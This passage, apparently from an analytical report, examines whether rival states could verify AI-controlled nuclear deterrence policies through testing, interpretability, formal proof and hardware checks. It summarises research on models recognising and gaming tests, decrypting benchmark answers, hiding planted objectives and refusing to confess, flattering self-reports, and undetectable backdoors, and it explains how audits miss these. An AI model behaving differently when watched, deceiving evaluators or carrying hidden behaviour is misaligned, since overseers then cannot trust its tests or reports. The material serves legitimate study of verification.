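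The experiment suggests that Bagwell's argument poorly predicts how people treat a slightly unreliable report. But the students knew the exact error rate, nobody could tamper with the chips, and they could learn from several rounds with little at stake. A government facing its first crisis with a new policy has none of these advantages. The first-round results, in which only 7 of 20 leaders pushed when the error was 10 per cent, may be more relevant to such a case.

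Learned policies might not behave like the students. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, compared several models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's game. Commitment was the only possible result under noise in just one model, where players continuously shift towards the best reply to current behaviour. All the others could settle on the equilibrium without commitment. The abstract of another version, *Loss of Commitment?*, describes the equilibrium without commitment as typically the only long-run outcome.

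These models are much simpler than the training of a modern neural network, so they cannot predict what a particular policy will do. But they show that the learning process can determine whether a threat still deters when it is observed with a small error. A target policy trained against opponents that nearly always retaliate will receive very few true reports that an opponent won't retaliate, and may learn to ignore the reports. Its rival could then abandon retaliation without provoking an attack. A policy trained against a more varied set of opponents would gain more from acting on the reports.

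## Can tests of behaviour show how a policy would respond?

The target's reports about a policy can come from black-box tests, in which a tester feeds the policy inputs and records its outputs without looking inside. Such tests suit deterrence because the target only has to predict when the deterrer's policy will retaliate, not why. A tester with a running copy of the policy can also repeat the same crisis as often as it likes, or change one detail and see whether the response changes.

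### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester shows the policy 300 harmless incidents, such as stray aircraft and radar faults, and it never retaliates. Its true rate of false retaliation could still be above zero. If the rate were 1 per cent, the policy would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 tests, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

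If a policy passes n independent tests with no failure, the 95 per cent upper limit p on its failure rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The calculation is valid if the test incidents come from the same mix as the real ones.

With a limit of 1 per cent, a policy that faces 1,000 real incidents a year could still retaliate falsely about ten times a year. It takes 3,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to one a year. For a 95 per cent chance of a decade without a false retaliation, the rate would have to be about 1 in 200,000, which takes roughly 600,000 clean tests to establish. A computer could run that many tests if someone could supply that many different incidents.

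It takes far less evidence to show that a threat would deter a single attack. In the running example, p1, the chance of punishment after an attack, has to exceed p0, the chance of punishment after restraint, by more than 0.1. Suppose the policy retaliates in six simulated attacks out of six and holds back in six harmless incidents out of six. The exact formula puts the limit on each failure rate at 39 per cent. Even if both rates are that high, p1 is about 0.61 and p0 about 0.39, so the gap is still about 0.2. (Both limits hold together with about 90 per cent confidence.)

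But the target has to hold back many times. If it goes through 1,000 harmless incidents in a year and the policy strikes by mistake in 1 per cent of them, the target will almost certainly be struck at least once. Over the year, restraint is then hardly safer than attacking. Even if an attack always brings retaliation, p0 for the year stays below 0.9 only if the policy strikes by mistake in fewer than about 0.23 per cent of incidents. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 1,300 tests with no mistaken strike.

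The tests also have to differ from one another. Willison (2025) quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic on scenarios meant to tempt its model Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a financial crime. The scenarios were many similar variants of three core ones. If a policy responds the same way to every variant of a scenario, 300 such tests provide only as much evidence as three, and three tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

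### Attacks that no one tested

Tests can support an assurance better than they can support a threat. Harmless incidents happen all the time, so an owner can record some and replay them, but attacks are rare, and the owner may have no recordings of any.

Tests on chatbots show how well replaying works in good conditions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. They used how often it misbehaved to forecast how often it would do so after release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

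The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The main cause seems to have been a poor match between the simulated environment and the real one. With an error of that size, an owner who forecast one false retaliation every two years could see about ten a year.

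Rare failures are even harder to find. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Testing for an attack that has never happened requires an invented scenario. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried something similar with 12 language models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. They generated new scenarios from descriptions of the original ones and checked whether each model misbehaved most in the same kinds of situation in both sets. The correlation averaged only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It reached 0.56 in an evaluation of harmful behaviour by AI agents, so invented scenarios are sometimes much more informative than the average suggests.

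Even very large test programmes leave gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that another AI model probed each of them in about 4,100 sessions. It also lists weak coverage of very long interactions, several AI systems working together and languages other than English, all of which could easily feature in an international crisis.

An attacker can also choose how to attack. Suppose a policy retaliates against 999 of every 1,000 possible kinds of attack. An attacker that picks one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping punishment. But an attacker with a copy of the policy can try random attacks on the copy until one goes unpunished, and it has a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 3,000 tries. It then knows that p1 is 0 for that attack, however high the average is across all attacks. A tester checking a threat therefore has to look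 for the attack most likely to go unpunished.

### Policies that recognise a test

The 3/n calculation also fails if the policy behaves differently when someone is testing it, and language models are getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three companies' families the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of AI agents at work.

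Standard tests can be even easier to spot. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Formatting, such as exam-style questions, often gave the tests away. The model classified just 5.1 per cent of replayed real conversations as tests, so realistic inputs can greatly reduce the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

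Li and colleagues and Williams and colleagues asked their models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, but some models do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-search test worked out which test it was and decrypted the answers. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the result very tentative.

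Other evidence suggests that the label "test" matters less than what the model thinks the test is measuring. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one changed them in opposite directions. So a tester can't assume that a policy behaves worse in real use than in tests.

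Anthropic looked for signs that its models recognised tests, both in their internal activity and in their words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit records, the model's internal activity linked recognising a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this recognition changed the model's behaviour. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects.

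A low average rate of mistaken strikes in tests would not reassure a rival worried about one decision. Suppose a policy strikes by mistake in 20 per cent of real harmless incidents but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. It will strike in only 0.2 per cent of tests, so it has about a 55 per cent chance of getting through 300 tests without a strike. If it did, the tester would conclude that the rate was below 1 per cent, yet 1,000 real harmless incidents would produce about 200 false retaliations. An owner who wanted to deceive a rival could train the policy to behave differently in tests, which would be an undetectable deviation of the kind that Duclaux and colleagues studied.

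A policy might also mistake a real attack for a test, because nearly every nuclear attack in its training data would have been an exercise, a simulation or fiction. If it did, it might do nothing because there seemed to be nothing to defend, or launch everything because nothing seemed to be at stake. Anthropic's audit measures whether models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that their situation isn't real. Claude Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.

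Some evaluators have responded by declining to draw conclusions. Anthropic withheld its full results for the blackmail and murder scenarios because it did not trust them to represent real extreme situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. The paper also found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined, so a model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed.

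### Asking the policy, or testing a similar one

If the policy is a language model, the rival could ask it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar found this nearly useless, because a model's description of its own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.04 with how it behaved across situations. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models' answers seemed to reflect how AI assistants usually behave, and little about the specific model being asked.

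They were also biased in their own favour, giving rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A policy with the same bias would understate how often it strikes a restrained rival, making p0 look too low.

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53. A state could therefore learn something about a rival's policy by testing its own. But this worked mainly where models behave alike. In an evaluation of whether AI agents broke the policies they were supposed to follow, the correlation was −0.09, because the models differed so much. Predicting whether a military policy obeys its rules of engagement may be closer to that case than to the typical one.

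*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained to predict their own answers did better than other models trained to predict the same answers. Later researchers argued that this was because models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. If they are right, a rival that built a close imitation of the policy might predict it nearly as well as the policy itself could. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe itself also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to describe.

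### Paying to simulate the other side

Running a rival's policy takes money and effort, so each side has to consider how often the other will do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI invest it. If the AI is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company share equally. If the company has told it to steal, the company takes all $150,000. When Alice has no way to check the AI, the company usually cheats, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

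Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first. In the new equilibrium, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time, and Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company blindly. Trusting blindly gains her an average of 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250, and checking gains her the same, 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000. The company averages $25,000 whether it cheats or not, because cheating earns $150,000 only the one time in six that Alice doesn't check. Both sides are better off than before, although the equilibrium in which Alice expects cheating and walks away still exists.

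Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both sides when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. In a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, simulation helps only the simulator. In some other games, it helps only the player being simulated. It harms both players if their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

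In the deterrence game, simulation can leave the target worse off. If the target always simulates the deterrer's policy before deciding, the deterrer does best to adopt a policy of retaliation, so the target does not attack and gets 0. A target that could otherwise expect to attack unpunished, and get 10, would therefore prefer to be unable to simulate the policy.

When looking reduces the target's payoff by more, the deterrer bluffs more often, but the target looks just as often. In the earlier example, where looking reduced the target's payoff by 0.1, the target looked 3 per cent of the time and the deterrer adopted retaliation 99 per cent of the time. If the reduction rises to 5, the deterrer adopts retaliation only half the time. The target still looks 3 per cent of the time, because that rate keeps the deterrer indifferent between its two policies.

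The deterrer can gain by paying for the tests, much as one business partner in Schelling's example gained by buying the other a padlock. If the deterrer pays the target slightly more than the tests cost, the target always runs them and the deterrer always adopts a policy of retaliation. This removes the equilibrium in which an attack goes unpunished, which survives if the target has to pay anything for the tests.

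These results assume that the simulated AI can't detect the simulation, or can't react to it. That is a strong assumption for language models, given the evidence on test recognition. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulator always chooses its best reply to what it learns. This assumption fits a target deciding whether to attack, but not a deterrer that needs to carry out a threat against its own interests.

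### Who would let a rival run its policy?

A deterrer has a reason to let the target test its policy if the policy would retaliate, and a reason to refuse if the deterrer is bluffing. But refusal is not clear evidence of a bluff, because a deterrer whose policy would retaliate also has reasons to refuse. The target might copy the policy, learn from it how the deterrer's forces fight, or search it for an attack that goes unpunished.

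No state is known to have let a rival run a policy that controls its weapons. AI companies do let friendly outsiders run their models, on limited terms. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores and answers to a questionnaire, and could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR 2026). A hostile government would be unlikely to get terms this generous, or to trust the results if it did.

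A limit on the number of tests might suit both sides. Suppose again that a policy fails to retaliate against 1 in 1,000 kinds of attack. A rival that can try 3,000 attacks will probably find one of these, but a rival that can try only six has a 0.6 per cent chance, or more if it has some idea of where to look. In the running example, six simulated attacks and six harmless incidents are enough to show that the threat deters, but the rival would learn almost nothing about rare false retaliation from these tests. To test for that, the owner could run many more harmless incidents itself, in front of inspectors, without letting the rival choose them.

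The inspectors would still need realistic inputs. Real sensor recordings could reveal where a country's radars are and what they miss, so an owner will want to keep them secret. AI companies face a milder form of this problem. OpenAI notes that privacy usually prevents them from sharing real conversations with outside evaluators. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent private conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That loss is tolerable for a chatbot, but no public collection of real nuclear alerts exists.

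The version the rival tested may also differ from the one in use. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that another METR report calls "Model 3 Early". Delays like this are normal in honest testing. But a dishonest owner could show the rival one policy and install another, and testing the first policy's behaviour would not expose the switch, however many tests the rival ran.

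Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between models. They caution that OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. A rival would therefore have to test the network together with its instructions, sensors and surrounding software, and test again whenever the owner changed any of them.

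## Can interpretability or formal proof verify a threat or an assurance?

A test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. To verify an opaque policy completely, a rival would have to establish two statements about all of its inputs:

1. On every input that counts as an attack, the policy retaliates. This is the threat.
2. On every other input, it does not. This is the assurance.

If attacks are always punished and restraint never is, the chance of punishment is 1 after an attack (p1) and 0 after restraint (p0). A single exception to either claim makes that claim false.

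Someone first has to define an attack in terms of the inputs the policy receives. "An armed aircraft crosses the border" is clear enough to a general, but the policy receives radar echoes, and a lost airliner might produce the same ones. Two governments could probably agree on a definition for a policy that takes in a few positions and speeds, but agreeing would be much harder if the policy takes in camera images or intelligence reports.

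The two main ways to look inside a network are interpretability, the attempt to work out from its internals what it computes and why, and formal verification, the attempt to prove that it has a particular property, with or without an explanation. Deterrence can work without complete success at either, because in the running example it requires only that p1 exceed p0 by more than 0.1.

### What interpretability recovers

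As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability tools turn these into something people can read. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into "features", many of which match a recognisable topic. The logit lens shows which words a language model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about the activations in ordinary language. With steering, a researcher adds a chosen pattern to the activations and sees how the model's behaviour changes.

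Interpretability tools give clues about what a network represents, but these fall far short of a rule for what it will do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a hidden habit of hardcoding the answers to known tests into the code it wrote. A sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the AI agent investigating the model still failed to identify the habit. A rival might similarly find that a military policy has a feature for naval blockades without learning whether it would retaliate against one.

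### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers measure how well such tools work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two experiments from 2025 with human teams who did not know the answer. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, querying the models was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

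Human teams are scarce and can play each game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They planted 14 behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, in copies of a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all, and taught every model not to confess. The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

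With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool used another AI to write many fragments of text for the model to continue, and raised this to 58 per cent without examining the model's internals. Tools that did examine the internals helped with some of the easier models but, on average, made results slightly worse for those with the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, success averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools.

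One planted behaviour resembled a policy that a rival might fear because it makes an exception for one party. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped the investigator find this. The investigator usually succeeded when it could have the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

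Even an unreliable audit can help deterrence. Suppose the target thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the deterrer's policy has a hidden disposition to strike first, and no chance that it will strike first without one. To deter the target, p1 has to exceed 0.3. If an audit finds nothing, and it would have found such a disposition 58 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 9.5 per cent and p1 has to exceed only 0.195. If the audit would have found it just 22.2 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent.

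These figures overstate the audit's reliability, because they assume it never raises a false alarm. The investigator in AuditBench had ten guesses and a judge who knew the answer. A rival with ten suspicions would have no judge to tell it which, if any, were right. Steering a model towards honesty, one of the techniques in the study, often made it admit to faults it did not have.

AuditBench, co-written by several Anthropic employees, is cautious about what auditing can do in 2026. It reports that the raw output of interpretability tools is too long and noisy for an AI investigator to use directly. It also doesn't establish which of its training methods comes closest to matching how hard future models will be to audit. Behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually, so a real policy could be harder to audit than the paper's test models.

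### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification gives much stronger evidence when it works. The user specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output, such as "for every input in this range, the network does not fire". The software then proves the condition holds throughout the range, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

An annual competition shows how far the field has come. In 2026 the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. But most of the questions concerned small networks or narrow ranges of inputs, as these examples from the contest show:

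| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Range of inputs in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within set limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | parts of the range of possible encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | tiny changes to a given picture |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | changes to some or all pixels of a given picture |

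The first row is the closest to what deterrence needs because it covers every situation the system could meet, but its networks are also the smallest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some of the questions in the last row change only a single pixel. A proof that a policy ignores small changes to one picture of a fishing boat would not cover a picture of another boat. The model in AuditBench is about 500 times larger than the classifier in the last row.

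A simple example shows why larger problems are so hard. Suppose a network computes the same number x in two places and subtracts one copy from the other, so its score is always 0. It retaliates only if the score exceeds 0.05, so it never retaliates. The simplest proof method tracks the range of each number separately, without using the fact that the two copies are always equal. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method can conclude only that the score lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot rule out retaliation.

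The method can still complete the proof if it cuts the range of x into 20 pieces, because the two copies can then differ by at most 0.05 in each. But cutting each of five inputs into 20 pieces gives 3.2 million combinations, and 100 inputs give about 10^130. Good tools save an enormous amount of work by tracking how numbers vary together and cutting only where needed, but they still fail on some hard cases. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 questions about image networks trained to be easier to verify. The best tool failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

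Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it perform worse. One of those networks, designed to withstand fairly large changes in brightness, classified 57 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. The tool could prove for only 35 per cent that the answer would stay correct under every permitted change. An owner might not accept a similar loss of accuracy in a policy that has to recognise missiles.

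Formal proof is also difficult for language models, which are usually transformers, networks built around "attention heads" that determine which parts of a text to combine. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the largest possible change in a single head's output is NP-hard in general, even with only two pieces of text. An efficient method for every such case would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. The problem becomes tractable if the inputs can vary only by substitutions from a fixed list. This might make a policy easier to verify if it receives messages in a rigid format, although the result covers only one head at a time. Ataei tested the method on every head of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found bounds typically four to twenty times tighter than those of a standard tool. Combining these bounds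 into a guarantee about a whole model's decision would be a much larger task.

A rival would also need to trust the proof. One of the leading tools in the 2026 competition returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Tools also tend to assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so a proof may fail for an input very close to the line between retaliating and holding back. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that others can check. A target state could then check a proof with its own software instead of trusting the deterrer's.

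Progress could be quick. A two-person team took two months to produce the tool that came second in 2026, using an AI coding assistant to write it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that formal methods still apply only to small networks, but predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

### Behaviour that no efficient inspector can find

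Better tools may still have a limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that the holder of a secret key can trigger by slightly changing an input. It proves two main results about classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories such as "attack" and "no attack".

The first applies to any classifier and to inspectors who can only run it. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that no one without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. No feasible number of black-box tests would therefore reveal the backdoor.

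The second result applies to inspectors with full access to the model, including its weights and training data. For certain kinds of model, no efficient method can distinguish a classifier with a backdoor from an honestly trained one, because any such method would also solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

Both results require a dishonest trainer and depend on widely accepted but unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. The second covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It does not show that the deep networks in common use can hide behaviour this well, or that ordinary training ever produces such behaviour by accident. The investigators in AuditBench often did find what researchers had planted.

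In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the result to networks trained by any method, provided that the owner then scrambles them with a strong form of cryptography. An owner might have an honest reason to do this, such as protecting trade secrets, but a rival could refuse to accept a scrambled network. The extension remains purely theoretical. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) used ordinary scientific software to build a working version for one of the two original kinds of model. In statistical tests, they found no detectable difference between clean and altered models, in either the weights or the behaviour. They did not try to reproduce the mathematical argument that no other test could do better.

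In the deterrence game, a backdoor could undermine either half of a threat. It could stop a policy from retaliating after an attack, or make it strike a target that had held back. An owner who wanted to do this could do so more easily by feeding the policy false sensor data. The theorem is more worrying when someone else holds the key, such as a contractor who trained the policy or a foreign intelligence service that infiltrated the contractor. Even if the owner made sincere promises and inspected the policy thoroughly, the policy could then act against both the owner and the adversary.

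A completed proof would be reliable, because a proof about every input in a range also covers inputs that contain a secret trigger. The theorem limits how often anyone can find such a proof. No efficient tool can always certify honestly trained models of these kinds, because its failure to certify a model with a backdoor would then reveal the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could instead verify the training. Rival states could do this only if they let each other watch a weapon's policy being trained.

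### Is the inspected model the one in use?

A proof is no better than a test at exposing an owner who shows inspectors one network and installs another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes running models in a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip could confirm that the deployed weights and code match those the inspectors examined, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Basic versions may be available soon, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-funded state. In this case, the state with the most reason to tamper also holds the chip.

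The most detailed proposal of 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. It describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's use of AI. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use attached devices, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, though the hardware methods can probably be evaded until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation.

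The proposal is a poor fit for a weapon's policy because it covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It could help confirm how a state trained a large model. But a finished policy might run on a few chips in a bunker or an aircraft, where a network tap would be hard to install and few people could report that the policy had been replaced.

Inspection may also come too late. In one method, inspectors rerun a sample of the owner's recorded computations to check whether the declared model produced them. If the owner had used a different model for 1 per cent of its decisions, a random sample of 300 would expose this about 95 per cent of the time. But an owner could run the declared policy for years and replace it an hour before a war. The inspectors would find the switch in the records afterwards, when deterrence had already failed. A chip that could run only the declared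 policy would be far more useful, provided the owner could not connect the missiles to another chip.

### What inspection gives away

Even an honest inspection could reveal information the owner wants to keep secret. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that access to a network's weights can expose its design and some of the data used to train it. For a military policy, that data might show what a country's sensors can see. Verification software creates a more direct risk because, if the policy fails to retaliate against some kind of attack, the software's counterexample describes that attack.

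The two sides could agree that inspectors learn only whether the proof succeeded. This helps, but a rival that can choose its own questions can still learn a lot. Suppose the policy retaliates against all but one of a million kinds of attack. The rival asks whether the policy retaliates against every attack in the first half of the list. If the answer is yes, the exception is in the second half. Each further question halves the number of attacks that could be the exception, so 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to find it.

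The owner can avoid this by agreeing on a few questions in advance and running the proof privately first. If the software finds a gap, the owner can retrain the policy before any inspector arrives. The rival then sees only successful proofs, which are just as sound as if it had also seen the failures. Testing lacks this advantage, because an owner who reports only the successful tests is cheating.

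### Which half is worth reading?

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä doubts that advanced AI systems could read one another well enough to trust each other's commitments. Leskelä argues that early writing on AI safety imagined elegant systems whose goals others could look up, whereas current methods produce large, messy ones. Two AI systems trained in different ways might understand each other less well than two people do, since people share an evolutionary history that has adapted them to cooperate.

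Greater intelligence might not solve this. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still cannot explain most of what it does. A system could also set up a danger outside itself before inspection, such as a second weapon set to fire, which an accurate reading of its internals would miss. Dividing a mind into simple modules would not rule out trickery, because the mind could use a trustworthy module to deceive.

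But Leskelä also sees ways commitments could become verifiable. If being readable brings enough benefits, AI systems may redesign themselves to be easier to read, so poor trust could improve over time. Rivals could jointly build a much more powerful system to examine them both, although this might take more resources than the cooperation was worth. Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If A can read B, and B has good reason to trust C, then B can vouch for C to A. These are speculations about systems more capable than today's. For rival states in 2026, the doubts have better support, since useful proofs exist only for small networks and audits miss many of the behaviours they look for.

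Leskelä's most useful point for deterrence is that verification usually needs the other side's help. People will go to some trouble to verify a promise that benefits them, but have little reason to help someone else make a threat convincing. Suppose a deterrer in the deterrence game appears reckless, with p1 at 0.5 and p0 at 0.45, so the target attacks. The deterrer offers to change one of these values and let the target verify it.

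| What the target verifies | p1 | p0 | Value of attacking | Value of holding back | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.45 | −40 | −45 | attacks |
| A stronger threat | 1 | 0.45 | −90 | −45 | holds back |
| A stronger assurance | 0.5 | 0.01 | −40 | −1 | holds back |

Either change prevents the attack. But the stronger threat lowers the target's payoff from −40 to −45, so the target would do better to refuse inspection if the deterrer would strengthen the threat only when the target agreed to inspect it. Refusing is risky, though, because the deterrer might strengthen the threat anyway, and the target would find out only by attacking. The stronger assurance raises the payoff to −1, which gives the target a good reason to send inspectors and pay for them. Leskelä notes that very simple automatic mechanisms are an exception, because they can make a threat plain without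 much cooperation.

An assurance may also be easier to prove than a threat, because a proof of the threat has to cover every attack the target might invent, while a proof of the assurance can cover a narrower set of situations that both sides choose. For example, it could show that the policy never fires while nothing is within 200 kilometres of the border. The target can then meet that condition by staying farther away. The proof would still have to allow for faulty sensors and for other countries' aircraft, which the target does not control.

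A proven assurance is not enough on its own, because a policy that never fires would satisfy it. The target also needs some evidence that an attack would bring punishment, which a few tests can supply. With p0 practically zero, the six simulated attacks in the earlier testing example would be more than enough evidence for attacks of that kind.

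## Does automating the response make a threat more believable?

A target can reasonably doubt a threat that the deterrer would be worse off carrying out. An old answer is to let a machine retaliate, so that nobody has to choose to.

### The doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. An enemy who knew about the machine could not hope that American leaders would lose their nerve, because those leaders would have no say in the response. Kahn thought the machine would be an excellent deterrent, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill far too many people and nobody could stop it.

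In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that retaliates automatically, but it delays announcing the machine. An American general orders an attack, undeterred because he doesn't know the machine exists, and the machine ends the world.

### What Perimeter automated

The real Soviet system was Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, it was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation after a successful American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe it as semi-autonomous. Once someone activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still reach the Soviet leadership. If it could not, launch authority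 passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

David Hoffman, who wrote a book about Perimeter, said in an interview on Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers were stationed in the bunker. They had a checklist of three conditions: the system had been switched on, communication with the leadership had been lost, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three held, the officers could launch command rockets, which would then launch the missiles. Soviet planners also drew up a version without the officers but dropped it as too risky. Perimeter therefore automated the detection of an attack and the transfer of authority, but left the launch to people.

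Those people might have hesitated less than their leaders, since by then their country would have been under nuclear attack. But Perimeter's main purpose may have been to restrain Soviet leaders rather than to frighten the United States. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage from *Wired* magazine in which two Russian sources said it was meant to restrain them. A leader who received a doubtful warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if he died.

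If that worked, Perimeter made a mistaken Soviet strike less likely. In the deterrence game, it lowered the real chance of punishment after restraint. But Moscow kept the system secret, so Americans had no reason to lower their estimates of that chance, p0.

### Hiring someone to be stubborn

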